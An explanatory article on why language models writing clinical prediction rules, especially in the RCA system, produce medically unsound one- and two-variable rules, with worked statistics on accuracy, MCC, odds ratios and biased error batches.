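# Medically unsound one- and two-variable rules in clinical prediction by language models

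## Prediction rules in medicine and how they are scored

A clinical prediction rule is an explicit statement that predicts an outcome when a patient's recorded values meet certain conditions. An example is "If a patient's body mass index is above 25, predict diabetes." Each recorded item is a variable. This rule has one, body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The cut-off, the value at which the prediction changes, is 25. Doctors used such rules long before language models existed. Researchers now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to write rules from patient records, and some of these rules use only one or two variables and have no medical basis.

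Shao, Shen and colleagues (2025) use the BMI rule as an example of what a model should not write. Their paper, *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction*, describes Reflective Cognitive Architecture (RCA), a system in which a language model writes disease prediction rules and revises them after its own errors. The BMI rule is quoted in the prompt, the written instructions to the model, as unacceptable because "you cannot predict diabetes only based on BMI". However, people with diabetes tend to have a higher BMI than people without it, and the rule will be right about many patients. We therefore need to explain why the rule is unacceptable, and whether medical knowledge stated in the prompt, performance on patient data, or the judgement of clinicians should decide which rules stay. That requires some idea of what an acceptable rule looks like and what the usual scores measure.

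### An accepted rule: CURB-65

CURB-65 is a checklist for estimating the risk of death in adults in hospital with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital). The score runs from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five findings: confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/l, a respiratory rate of 30 breaths a minute or more, low blood pressure (systolic below 90 mmHg, or diastolic 60 mmHg or less), and age of 65 or over.

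The checklist comes from *Defining community acquired pneumonia severity on presentation to hospital* (2003), which pooled 1,068 patients from studies in the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Nine per cent of them died within 30 days. The death rate was 0.7% among patients with no points, 3.2% with one point and 3% with two, then rose to 17% with three, 41.5% with four and 57% with five.

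No single condition in CURB-65 is enough to classify a patient as high risk. A 70-year-old with none of the other findings scores one point and has a low risk. The rule "if the patient is 65 or over, predict death" uses the same variable and cut-off as the CURB-65 age condition, but it would predict death for roughly half of the patients in the study, whose mean age was 64. The medical content of CURB-65 lies largely in how it combines the conditions and in the modest increase in risk that each point implies.

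NICE's *Pneumonia* (2025), the current guideline of England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, classes a CURB-65 score of 0 or 1 as low risk, 2 as intermediate and 3 to 5 as high. NICE advises doctors to consider inpatient care at 3 or more, and discharge with follow-up at 0 or 1. It also tells them to use clinical judgement together with the score, since other illnesses or pregnancy can affect it. Under a companion NICE quality standard, adults with pneumonia should have a CURB-65 assessment in hospital.

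A rule is not flawed just because it is short. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) observe in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* that widely adopted guidelines are almost always short additive checklists of yes-or-no conditions. Clinicians have to remember the rule and apply it without a calculator, under time pressure and with interruptions.

### Three uses of a language model

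A language model can contribute to clinical prediction at different stages, and the significance of an unsound rule depends on the stage. A rule is unsound if its condition does not justify its prediction on medical grounds.

In direct prediction, the simplest arrangement, someone gives the model a patient's record and asks whether the patient has the disease. There is no written rule to inspect, only any explanation the model gives with its answer. Shao and colleagues tested a range of general-purpose models this way to compare them with RCA. In one case, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, predicted catheter-related thrombosis (CRT), a blood clot caused by a catheter placed in a vein, in a patient who had no clot. It had treated a D-dimer of 0.84 mg/l as a sign of high risk. D-dimer is a biomarker, a measured biological quantity that doctors use as a sign of disease, and it rises when the body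 forms and breaks down clots. The model may in effect have been applying a bad cut-off that was never written down.

In RCA, the model consults a rule base, which is a list of rules that it wrote earlier and continues to revise. For each new patient, the model receives the record as a short text, the rule base and a statistical summary of the training patients. The prompt allows the model to refer to the rules without limiting itself to them. Because the model may overrule any rule, a bad rule may do no harm in a given case, and a good rule does not guarantee a correct prediction.

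Rules can also run without the model. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (MHL), Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write its rules as a Python program and revise the program over several rounds. The finished program then makes every prediction "without invoking the LLM". AgentScore, the system of Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, limits the model further, to proposing rules. Fixed statistical tests decide which rules enter a checklist, and a clinician can fill in the checklist by hand. An unsound rule in code or a checklist applies to every patient exactly as written, but anyone can read it and remove it.

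### Scoring a rule on 100 patients

Suppose that a hospital tries out a rule on 100 patients, 10 of whom have the disease. The figures are invented.

| | Rule predicts disease | Rule predicts no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 7 (true positives, TP) | 3 (false negatives, FN) | 10 |
| Patients without it | 18 (false positives, FP) | 72 (true negatives, TN) | 90 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

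The base rate is the share of patients who have the disease, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the rule flags, 7 out of 10 or 70%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the rule does not flag, 72 out of 90 or 80%. Sensitivity and specificity need to be read together, because a rule that flags nearly everyone will have a high sensitivity even if it barely distinguishes patients with the disease from those without it. In one critical-care example from Xu and colleagues, the first program that MHL produced had a sensitivity of about 0.95 and a specificity of about 0.15, and the first few revisions mainly addressed this imbalance.

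Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 7 out of 25, or 28%. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that sensitivity is calculated backward in time, from patients known to be ill to what the rule predicted, whereas positive predictive value is calculated forward from the prediction, which is the doctor's position. Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate. If the same rule, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is applied to 1,000 patients of whom only 10 are ill, it still flags 7 of the ill but also flags 198 healthy people, and the positive predictive value drops to about 3%.

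Accuracy is the share of all patients for whom the prediction is correct. In the table this is 7 plus 72 out of 100, or 79%. A rule that ignores the patient and predicts "no disease" for everybody would have a higher accuracy of 90%, because it is right about the 90 patients without the disease, even though it misses all 10 ill patients. This figure is the always-no baseline, and it equals 100% minus the base rate. Any accuracy from a dataset with a rare disease should be reported with this baseline. Of the 315 cancer patients in the CRT dataset of Shao and colleagues, 32 had a clot, so always predicting "no clot" would be right for about 90% of them. Xu and colleagues tested MHL mostly on samples with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, where the always-no baseline is 50%. An accuracy of 75% would be poor on the CRT dataset but quite good on these balanced samples.

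The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is one attempt to get round this. It is the correlation between predictions and true labels, and it uses all four cells of the table:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the table, the MCC is (504 − 54) / √(25 × 10 × 90 × 75), or about 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and −1 is wrong every time. For the always-no rule, the formula gives zero divided by zero because the rule makes no positive predictions. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace the empty cells with a very small number, let that number shrink towards zero, and find that the MCC also goes to 0. Ranking by MCC therefore puts the table's rule (79% accuracy, MCC 0.35) above the always-no rule (90% accuracy, MCC 0), which is more sensible than the order by accuracy.

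Many systems, such as CURB-65, produce a graded score, and the user chooses the cut-off afterwards. The usual measure for these is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random patient with the disease has a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A yes-or-no rule can have an AUROC too, if ties count as half. Pairing each of the 10 ill patients in the table with each of the 90 healthy ones gives 900 pairs. The rule ranks 504 of them correctly and ties on 342, so its AUROC is (504 + 171) / 900 = 0.75. *Development and validation of a new scoring system for prognostic prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.672 for CURB-65 in predicting death among pneumonia patients aged 65 and over. The figure is probably low partly because everyone in this group gets the point for age, so that point doesn't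 help distinguish patients who die from those who survive.

Specialists disagree about which of these measures to trust. Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC once there is a fixed cut-off and regard AUROC as sensitive to an uneven mix of ill and healthy patients. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, find MCC hard to interpret, and object that neither accuracy nor MCC accounts for how harmful each kind of error is. The objection seems right for medicine, where missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm. In their example of a model for ovarian tumours, surgeons might accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer they treat properly. Van Calster and colleagues prefer net benefit, which weights false positives by this ratio and subtracts them from true positives. At nine to one, the rule in the table scores 7 − 18/9 = 5 points per 100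 patients. Predicting "no disease" for everyone is more accurate than the rule but scores 0, and flagging everyone also scores 0, since 10 − 90/9 = 0.

### Training, validation and test data

All of these scores depend on which patients are used to compute them. A rule fitted to one group of patients will usually score better on that group than on others, because it partly reflects chance patterns in that group. Researchers therefore split their data. In MHL, the model writes and revises its program using statistics and misclassified patients from the training data. Xu and colleagues use the validation data to choose among the versions, and do not pass those results back to the model. They use the test data only once, after the choice is final.

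Scoring a rule only on held-out patients leaves a small sample. Shao and colleagues split their datasets 3:1:1, which leaves 63 of the 315 CRT patients for the test. At a base rate of 10%, only about six of those 63 have a clot, so detecting one more or one fewer can shift the sensitivity by about 15 percentage points.

A test set of this sort still comes from the same place as the training set. Van Calster and colleagues call this kind of check internal validation. External validation means testing a fixed rule on patients from another hospital, country or period. The original CURB-65 study has "international derivation and validation" in its title, but its validation was internal, because the validation patients were a fifth of the same pooled data.

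### Association, cause and sufficiency

A good score can show that a variable is associated with a disease. In the diabetes data that Shao and colleagues used, the mean BMI was 35.4 among patients with diabetes and 30.3 among those without. The averages differ, but the individual BMIs in the two groups overlap widely.

A variable can predict a disease without causing it. D-dimer rises with thrombosis because clots produce it, and lowering it would not dissolve the clot. For prediction, such a marker can be more useful than a cause. A catheter can cause clots by injuring the wall of the vein and setting off inflammation, but all 315 patients in the CRT dataset had had a catheter and only 32 had a clot. In that group, the rule "if the patient has a catheter, predict thrombosis" has a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of zero, and a positive predictive value of 10%, which is the base rate.

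A rule with one condition needs a variable that is sufficient, meaning that it alone settles the prediction well enough for someone to act on it. A variable can be associated with an outcome, or even cause it, without being sufficient. D-dimer is not sufficient, at least for ruling out a clot. The RCA prompt includes a worked example of a patient who had a clot despite a D-dimer of 0.1 mg/l, well within the normal range. Sufficiency is also never quite complete in practice. Even among patients with the full five points on CURB-65, 43% survived. A 57% risk of death is enough to justify keeping someone in hospital but nowhere near enough to justify stopping treatment.

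## The rejected rules and what is wrong with each

Shao and colleagues wrote separate RCA prompts for the three diseases they studied, which were diabetes, CRT and heart disease. For each disease, one prompt tells the model to revise its rules after errors, and another tells it to check the rule base and delete bad rules. Both prompts contain the same example of a rule to avoid, and the checking prompt adds a second about outliers (values far outside the range of the other patients), for a total of six rejected rules across the three diseases.

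| Disease | Rejected rule about named variables | Rejected rule about outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | BMI above 25: predict diabetes | Diastolic blood pressure of 80 to 90 mmHg, but some numerical value is an extreme outlier: diabetes less likely |
| CRT | BMI between 10 and 50, and an earlier CRT: predict no CRT | D-dimer of 0.1 to 0.79, but some numerical value is an extreme outlier: CRT less likely |
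| Heart disease | Blood pressure above 160, and diabetes: predict no heart disease | C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) of 10 to 12, but some numerical value is an extreme outlier: heart disease less likely |

Shao and colleagues reject all three rules about named variables because nobody can predict the disease from those variables alone. That is true but explains little, since it would also exclude some one-variable rules that make medical sense. Hingorani (2025), in *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, argues that age alone predicts heart attacks and strokes about as well as models that combine age with other risk factors. A simple alternative to genetic testing would then be to offer statins and blood pressure drugs to everyone over 50 who can safely take them. This one-variable policy is defensible largely because the drugs are cheap and fairly safe, so treating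 someone who would never have had a heart attack does limited harm.

Knowing how many variables a rule uses is also little help in repairing it. The BMI rule for diabetes needs better information. The CRT and heart disease rules predict in the wrong direction, and adding several more conditions would not correct that.

### BMI above 25

Shao and colleagues publish RCA's statistical summary of the patients in the diabetes training set, which is detailed enough for a rough test of the BMI rule. The following calculation uses those figures, but they do not report the result themselves.

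The summary lists how many patients had each number of pregnancies. The counts add up to 1,081 patients without diabetes and 580 with it. The base rate is therefore 35%, and always predicting "no diabetes" would be correct for 65% of patients.

For BMI, the summary gives percentiles. The 25th percentile among patients without diabetes is 25.4, so at least three-quarters of them, or 811 people, have a BMI above 25. The rule wrongly flags every one of them. Among patients with diabetes the 5th percentile is 26.4, so the rule flags at least 95% of this group. Suppose, in the rule's favour, that it flags all 580 patients with diabetes and raises no more than the minimum of 811 false alarms:

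| | BMI above 25 | BMI 25 or below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with diabetes | 580 | 0 | 580 |
| Patients without it | 811 | 270 | 1,081 |
| Total | 1,391 | 270 | 1,661 |

The positive predictive value is at most 580 out of 1,391, or about 42%, and the accuracy is at most 850 out of 1,661, or about 51%. Predicting "no diabetes" for everyone would be 65% accurate.

The rule in this table has an MCC of 0.32, which is better than the always-no rule's 0. BMI carries some information here, but the rule predicts diabetes from a high BMI, when a low BMI is more informative. Nearly everyone with diabetes in this group has a BMI above 25, so diabetes is unlikely in patients with a BMI of 25 or below, and roughly 10% or less of them have it. A BMI above 25 only raises the probability from 35% to 42% at best.

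Raising the BMI cut-off would not fix the rule. At 35.4, the 75th percentile for patients without diabetes, false alarms fall to a quarter of that group, but the rule misses more than half of the patients with diabetes, whose median BMI is 34.3. Blood glucose separates the two groups better. A glucose cut-off of 124 produces the same share of false alarms and finds between half and three-quarters of the patients with diabetes, probably about 70%. The main fault of the BMI rule is therefore that people with and without diabetes have similar BMIs.

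It is unclear which patients the summary describes. It covers 1,661 people, but Shao and colleagues report using 415 cases, of which a 3:1:1 split would put only 249 in the training set. The summary may come from a larger version of the same public dataset. The rule would probably do about as badly on the smaller sample, because the base rates are close (35% in the summary and 37% among the 415 cases).

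### Why a risk factor can be a poor classifier

A well-known risk factor for diabetes can do this badly because a variable can be strongly associated with a disease and still predict it poorly. Statisticians have long pointed this out, and *Limitations of the Odds Ratio* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2005) shows why with a short piece of algebra.

Medical studies often report the strength of a risk factor as an odds ratio. This is the odds of having the risk factor among people with the disease, divided by the same odds among people without it. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. If we treat the risk factor as a yes-or-no rule, the odds ratio follows from two error rates:

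Odds ratio = [TPR / (1 − TPR)] × [(1 − FPR) / FPR]

TPR, the true positive rate, is the sensitivity. FPR, the false positive rate, is 1 minus the specificity.

Pepe and colleagues give the example of oestrogen replacement therapy without a second hormone to balance it, which epidemiologists consider a strong risk factor for cancer of the womb lining. Its odds ratio is about 3. If a marker of this strength wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, the second bracket is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the first must be 3/9, or one-third. The sensitivity is therefore 25%, which means the marker misses three out of four people with the disease.

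Conversely, finding 80% of people with the disease at a 10% false-positive rate requires an odds ratio of (0.8/0.2) × (0.9/0.1) = 4 × 9 = 36. The table below applies the formula to a range of odds ratios, including the values of 1.5, 10 and 50 that *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* uses to make the same argument about genes.

| Odds ratio | Sensitivity with 10% false positives | False positives if sensitivity is 80% |
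|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14% | 73% |
| 3 | 25% | 57% |
| 10 | 53% | 29% |
| 36 | 80% | 10% |
| 50 | 85% | 7% |

The BMI rule fits this pattern. If its sensitivity is 95% and its false positive rate is 75% (the limits from the percentiles), its odds ratio is 19 × 1/3, or about 6.3. That is twice the odds ratio in the oestrogen example, and researchers who found it would reasonably call BMI a strong risk factor. A rule with a sensitivity of 41% and a false positive rate of 10% would have the same odds ratio but be useful for quite different purposes, which is why Pepe and colleagues want researchers to report both error rates instead of a single measure of association.

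The formula above is for yes-or-no markers. For a marker measured on a scale, such as BMI, the result depends on how far apart the groups with and without the disease are, compared with the spread within each group. Hingorani judges a test by the share of people with the disease it detects when its cut-off wrongly flags 5% of people without it, and calls 15% poor and 80% good. In the diabetes summary, a BMI cut-off of 42.4 wrongly flags 5% of the patients without diabetes and detects between 5% and 25% of those with it.

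A measurement can find 80% of the people who will become ill if the averages of the two groups are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, assuming both groups have bell-shaped distributions of equal width. The average BMIs in the diabetes data differ by 5.1. The percentiles suggest a standard deviation of nearly 7, so the gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Hingorani also expresses the requirement as an odds ratio. People in the top fifth of the scale would need 2,284 times the odds of disease of people in the bottom fifth. A typical genetic risk score, which adds up the effects of many DNA variants, has a ratio of 3 and finds 11% of the people who will become ill.

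Hingorani writes about screening, where the low base rate makes false alarms common. Doctors may accept a weaker test for patients who already have symptoms. The formula still applies to these patients, since neither of its error rates depends on the base rate, but a false alarm has different consequences for them.

Adding a second variable doesn't always improve a one-variable rule much, though the reason that Shao and colleagues give seems to favor adding one. Pepe and colleagues describe two blood markers for pancreatic cancer, CA-19-9 and CA-125. At a 5% false-positive rate, CA-19-9 alone finds 68% of cases. CA-125 is clearly associated with the cancer even after allowing for CA-19-9, with an odds ratio of 2.54, but using both markers finds only 71%. Hingorani goes further and holds that a factor that predicts poorly alone will also add little to a model. This seems right for any one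 weak factor, but several can improve a prediction together if each contributes something separate, as the conditions in CURB-65 do.

### What BMI can show about a patient

The calculation above depends on one group of patients, in which even those without diabetes had a high average BMI. In a thinner group, fewer healthy people would have a BMI above 25, so the rule would raise fewer false alarms. There is also a medical objection to the rule that does not depend on the dataset.

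Doctors use BMI as an approximate measure of body fat. *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (Rubino, Cummings et al., 2025) reports the conclusions of a commission of 58 experts for *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*. The commission found that BMI can over- or underestimate body fat. It recommends using BMI as a stand-in for health risk only in populations, in epidemiological studies and in screening, and not as a measure of one person's health. At least 90% of the commissioners agreed with each recommendation, and 76 organisations have endorsed them.

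The commission wants doctors to confirm excess fat by measuring body fat directly or by adding a measurement such as waist circumference or waist-to-height ratio to BMI. If BMI is above 40, doctors can assume excess fat. The commission also distinguishes clinical obesity, in which excess fat has impaired the organs or daily activities, from preclinical obesity, in which the organs still work normally. People with preclinical obesity have a higher risk of type 2 diabetes, but many do not have it.

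The rule "if BMI is above 25, predict diabetes" assumes that a high BMI means excess fat, that the excess fat has affected the body's control of blood sugar, and that the effect is large enough to count as diabetes. Each assumption fails for some patients. The cut-off is also low, because obesity is usually defined as a BMI of 30 or more, with lower values for some ethnic groups.

Two recent papers show where the assumptions fail. *Beyond BMI*, which studies how the commission's criteria would change the number of Americans classed as obese, notes that BMI does not distinguish fat from muscle or bone, or show where the fat is. *Clinical evaluation and treatment of obesity in women across selected life stages* contrasts a patient with a BMI of 37 and no complications with a patient with a BMI of 28, fat around the abdomen and severe metabolic disease. The BMI rule would predict diabetes for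 both. If we raised the cut-off to 30 to reduce false alarms, the rule would still flag the healthier patient but miss the sicker one.

Rubino and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they write, in one place, that BMI provides "no information about health at the individual level". In the diabetes data, diabetes was much less likely in people with a BMI of 25 or below. That is information about an individual, though a doctor could not make a diagnosis from it. In their summary, they call the information "inadequate", which fits the evidence better.

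The commission's acceptance of BMI for screening also suggests how to repair the rule without adding a variable. The repaired rule would be "If BMI is above 25, consider a blood test for diabetes." A BMI above 25 cannot justify a prediction of diabetes, but it could plausibly justify this advice, because the blood test will identify the false alarms. Whether the test is worthwhile at that cut-off depends on its cost and on the patient's age and other risks.

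### An earlier clot as a reason to predict no clot

The rejected CRT rule appears to have two conditions, a BMI between 10 and 50 and an earlier catheter-related clot. The BMI condition excludes almost nobody. A person 1.70 metres tall would have to weigh less than 29 kg or more than 145 kg to fall outside it. Even in the diabetes data, where many patients were heavy, at least 95% of each group had a BMI below 50. Without the BMI condition, the rule becomes "if the patient has had CRT before, predict no CRT" and makes nearly the same predictions.

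The wide range also loses useful information. *Prevention of Peripherally Inserted Central Catheter (PICC)-Associated Vein Thrombosis in Cancer* (Fioretti, Scicchitano and colleagues, 2025) reviews the risks of catheters inserted through a vein in the arm. It cites a systematic review in which 28% of patients with a BMI of 25 or more had a clot, compared with 13% of patients with a lower BMI. A BMI range of 10 to 50 puts nearly all of these patients in the same group.

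The direction of the rule's other condition is wrong. In *Risk Factors of Catheter-Related Thrombosis (CRT) in Cancer Patients*, Saber, Moua and colleagues (2011) pooled patient records from clinical trials and prospective studies. A history of deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein, roughly doubled the odds of CRT (odds ratio 2.03, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 3.92). The interval is wide and its lower end is close to 1, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The direction is less doubtful, because Fioretti and colleagues describe a separate prospective study that also found earlier clots to be predictive, and the Michigan, Padua, Wells and revised Geneva scores, all checklists for clot risk, count earlier clots as a reason for concern.

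This evidence is mostly about earlier clots in general, whereas the rule is about earlier clots from a catheter. It would be surprising if catheter clots had the opposite effect. The RCA prompt also contains a worked example in which having no earlier CRT counts as lowering the risk.

The reversed rule could still score well. Suppose that 10% of patients without an earlier clot develop CRT, which is close to the base rate in the CRT dataset. Their odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 2.03 gives odds of about 0.23, or a probability of 18%, for patients with an earlier clot. Predicting "no CRT" would be right for 82% of these patients because CRT is uncommon, even though the condition selects patients at greater risk.

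The mistake can go unnoticed in a small dataset. If a training set contained five patients with an earlier clot, and each had an 18% risk of a new one, there would be a 36% chance that none of them had a new clot and the rule was correct for every patient it covered.

Reversing the rule would correct its direction but not make it a good rule. "If the patient has had CRT before, predict CRT" would be wrong for about 82% of the patients it flagged, on the same assumptions. Earlier clots belong in a checklist with other risk factors, and even a checklist may not predict clots well. The Michigan score, for example, combines a history of clots with active cancer, catheter design, the presence of another catheter and the white cell count. In a study of 23,010 patients, only 4.7% of those in its highest risk class had a clot.

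### High blood pressure and diabetes as reasons to predict a healthy heart

The heart disease rule has the same fault, but more obviously. It predicts "no heart disease" for patients who have both diabetes and a blood pressure above 160, although diabetes and high blood pressure are established risk factors for heart disease. Assuming the rule means systolic pressure in mmHg, a reading above 160 is well into the range that doctors treat.

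As with CRT, the base rate can hide the error. In Shao and colleagues' heart disease dataset, 193 of the 965 patients (20%) had the disease. If high blood pressure and diabetes together doubled a patient's risk to 40%, a model that had to answer yes or no for such patients would still be right more often if it answered no.

The prediction may therefore be defensible for many of these patients, but not because they have high blood pressure and diabetes. A doctor who read the rule could reasonably conclude that having both conditions protects the heart, and might be less inclined to investigate. It would be more accurate to leave out both conditions and state that most patients in the dataset did not have heart disease.

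### Rules that depend on outliers

The outlier rules combine a medical criterion with a requirement that at least one numerical value, no matter which, be an extreme outlier. For CRT, the medical criterion is a D-dimer between 0.1 and 0.79, which makes a clot somewhat less likely. The CRT records have six numerical variables, including age, platelet count and haemoglobin. A platelet count that is far too high and one that is far too low would both meet the outlier requirement, although they have different causes and different implications for clotting.

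Many extreme values are recording errors with no medical meaning. Shao and colleagues describe a 64-year-old patient in the CRT dataset with a platelet count of 2,300 and a haemoglobin of 1,350, where the averages were about 230 and 118. A misplaced decimal point would explain both. The haemoglobin value is impossible if the unit is grams per litre, since it is several times higher than the concentration inside a red blood cell. Other models in the study often treated the large numbers as signs of high risk and predicted a clot, but the patient had none. RCA correctly predicted no clot, and in its explanation it described the values as probable entry errors or extreme abnormalities and advised checking them.

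A model that learned from this patient could easily make the opposite mistake and produce a rule that outliers make CRT less likely. Either way, it would be treating a possible typing error as a fact about the patient's body. The rule might fit the training data if a few patients with errors in their records happened to have no clot, but that would be no reason to expect the same of the next patient with an error.

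Some extreme values are real, and the outlier rule could be dangerous for patients who have them. Certain blood cancers can push the platelet count into the thousands, and Fioretti and colleagues list a raised platelet count among the factors associated with catheter clots. The rule would count such a patient's platelets as evidence against a clot. Shao and colleagues have RCA give extreme values less weight and refer the case to a person, without trying to separate real extremes from errors. This seems sensible, since the number alone often cannot show which it is.

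Some recording problems do not look like outliers. In the diabetes summary, at least 5% of the patients with diabetes have a blood pressure of 0, which no living patient could have, and at least half have an insulin level of 0. These zeros are almost certainly missing measurements. They are less common among patients without diabetes, whose 5th percentile for blood pressure is 44 and whose median insulin is 40.

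A rule such as "if insulin is 0, predict diabetes" would therefore be associated with diabetes in this dataset. It would also sound medical, because people with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin. Doctors order tests for a reason, so whether a test was ordered can be informative, but a rule that relies on this should refer to the missing test, not the patient's insulin. At a hospital that leaves missing results blank, the insulin rule would flag almost nobody.

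## How a language model comes to write such a rule

Language models probably wrote rules like the six above, since Shao and colleagues describe the examples in RCA's checking prompt as major errors they had identified. They do not trace how any of these errors arose, but RCA's design suggests several explanations, most of which would apply to any system in which a language model writes rules from patient records.

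### RCA's loop

RCA first turns each patient's row of data into a short text, such as "D-dimer is 3.16, no chemotherapy". It also produces the statistical summary, which gives the mean and percentiles of each numerical variable and counts for the others, separately for patients with and without the disease. A language model then works in three roles, each with its own prompt. Shao and colleagues built one version of RCA on Qwen2.5-72B and another on GPT-4.1.

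The predicting model, M_pred, handles one patient at a time:

(ŷ, ê) ← M_pred(x, Rᵏ⁻¹, D)

Here x is the patient's record as text, Rᵏ⁻¹ is the current rule base and D is the statistical summary. The model returns a yes-or-no prediction, ŷ, and a short written explanation, ê.

RCA compares each prediction with the true diagnosis and collects the patients for whom the prediction was wrong:

S = conc(s₁, s₂, …, s_T), with T = 25

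Each s is one patient's record with the true diagnosis, and "conc" joins the records into a single text. A batch holds up to 25 patients. The reflecting model, M_ref, uses the batch to rewrite the rule base:

Rᵏ ← M_ref(S, Rᵏ⁻¹, D)

At the start there are no rules to revise, so the model writes the initial ones from the errors and the summary.

At the end of each pass through the training patients, the checking model, M_chk, reviews the result:

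R̂ᵏ ← M_chk(Rᵏ, D)

The language model that checks the rule base is prompted to delete rules that contradict medical knowledge, rely on outliers or are too specific to certain patients. The checked rule base, R̂ᵏ, replaces the old one, and the next pass begins. RCA makes 15 passes for CRT and diabetes and 25 for heart disease. After the last pass, the rule base stays fixed, and the predicting model uses it for the test patients.

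The reflecting model receives data only on patients for whom the predictions failed, so it cannot count how often a rule was right. The checking model receives no patient data. None of these equations calculates the accuracy of an individual rule, so a bad rule stays until a model judges that it should be removed.

### One patient in the loop

Shao and colleagues illustrate the loop with a scenario from the CRT data. Partway through training, the rule base contains a rule that patients on chemotherapy with a central catheter are at high risk if their D-dimer is above 0.50 mg/l. One such patient has a D-dimer of 0.58 mg/l, so the predicting model applies the rule and predicts CRT, but the patient has no clot.

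The reflecting model attributes the error to the patient's low granulocyte-to-lymphocyte ratio (GLR) of 0.94. The GLR compares two types of white blood cell and tends to rise with inflammation. The model proposes a new rule that predicts no CRT when the GLR is between 0.9 and 1.0 and the D-dimer is between 0.4 and 0.6, regardless of risk factors such as chemotherapy. The rule corrects the error only because the model drew both narrow ranges around this one patient's laboratory values.

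The checking model then compares the proposed rule with the statistical summary. Among training patients without CRT, the GLR is typically between 0.86 and 2.63, and three-quarters have a D-dimer of 1.12 or less. The model widens both of the rule's ranges to match. Under the final rule, patients with a GLR of 0.86 to 2.63 and a D-dimer below 1.12 are less likely to develop CRT, even if they are having chemotherapy.

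A single error has now produced a rule that covers a large share of patients. Widening the ranges makes the rule less specific to one patient but does not test it. Both new ranges come from patients without clots, and the scenario includes no figure for how many patients with clots also fall inside them.

Similar widening might explain why the rejected CRT rule has a BMI condition that no doctor would think of writing. A model could have started with a narrow range around the BMIs of a few patients and extended it to 10 to 50 to make the rule more general, though this is a guess.

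### Small batches of errors

Twenty-five patients are very few compared with the number of rules a model could write about them. Suppose a dataset has 17 yes-or-no variables (the CRT records also have 17, though some are numerical). Each is true for half of the patients and is unrelated to the disease and to the other variables, so any rule based on them is worthless.

Seventeen variables form 17 × 16 / 2 = 136 pairs. Each pair allows four conditions (yes and yes, yes and no, no and yes, no and no), which makes 544 conditions. In a batch of three patients with the disease and 22 without it, a given condition applies to any one patient with a probability of 1/4, so the probability that it applies to none of the three with the disease is (3/4)³, or about 42%. By chance alone, about 230 of the 544 conditions will apply to none of the three.

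Each of these 230 conditions gives a rule, "if this condition holds, predict no disease", that makes no mistakes in the batch. The rule also looks well supported, because it typically applies to five or six of the 22 patients without the disease. Rules that predict disease are much less likely to look perfect by chance, because the condition would have to hold for at least one ill patient and none of the 22 others. On average, fewer than one of the 544 conditions does this.

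More patients would expose most of the false patterns. The CRT training set should contain about 19 patients with a clot. If a model could check its rules against all 19, only about two of the 544 conditions would still apply to none of them.

Unlike the variables in this example, some real findings are rare. Suppose that 5% of patients without CRT and 10% of patients with it have had an earlier catheter clot. In about half of all batches of three patients with CRT and 22 without it, at least one patient without CRT would have had an earlier clot and no patient with CRT would. In those batches, an earlier clot would look protective, even though it is twice as common among patients with CRT.

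A language model does not search through every condition, and its medical knowledge should lead it to reject many of them. The calculation shows only that a batch of errors contains little evidence against a bad rule once the model has proposed it.

### Which patients end up in the batch

The batch is also a biased sample, since it contains only patients the model got wrong. Shao and colleagues tested models that had the same statistical summary and example patients as RCA, but no rule base. RCA's own predicting model is in nearly the same position at the start of training, so these tests give some idea of which patients it would get wrong.

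On the CRT data, GPT-5 was right for only 29% of the 63 test patients, although about 90% of patients in the dataset had no clot. Its published scores are enough to work out what went wrong. The accuracy means 18 correct predictions and 45 errors. Shao and colleagues also report the F1-score, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). GPT-5's F1-score of 0.1176 requires three true positives, which leaves 15 true negatives. Its MCC of 0.0024 then fits only one division of the errors, with 44 false positives and one false negative. The same calculation works for the other two diseases:

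| Dataset | Test patients | Without the disease, but GPT-5 predicted it | With the disease, but GPT-5 missed it | Prediction in the rejected rule about named variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | 63 | 44 | 1 | No CRT |
| Heart disease | 193 | 142 | 7 | No heart disease |
| Diabetes | 83 | 4 | 17 | Diabetes |

If the training errors were similar, nearly every patient in a CRT or heart disease batch would be someone without the disease whom the model had predicted to be ill, and the obvious correction would be a rule that predicts "no disease". Most errors in the diabetes data were missed cases, so the obvious correction there is a rule that predicts diabetes. The rejected rules for each dataset make these same predictions.

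This could also explain why the CRT and heart disease rules treat risk factors as signs of lower risk. A model is most likely to wrongly predict disease for patients who have risk factors, so the batch will contain many patients with risk factors and no disease. A rule based on what these patients have in common would easily get the direction of the effect wrong. RCA's heart disease prompt includes a worked example of such a patient, a 35-year-old man with diabetes, a blood pressure of 159 and no heart disease. The rejected rule describes almost the same combination.

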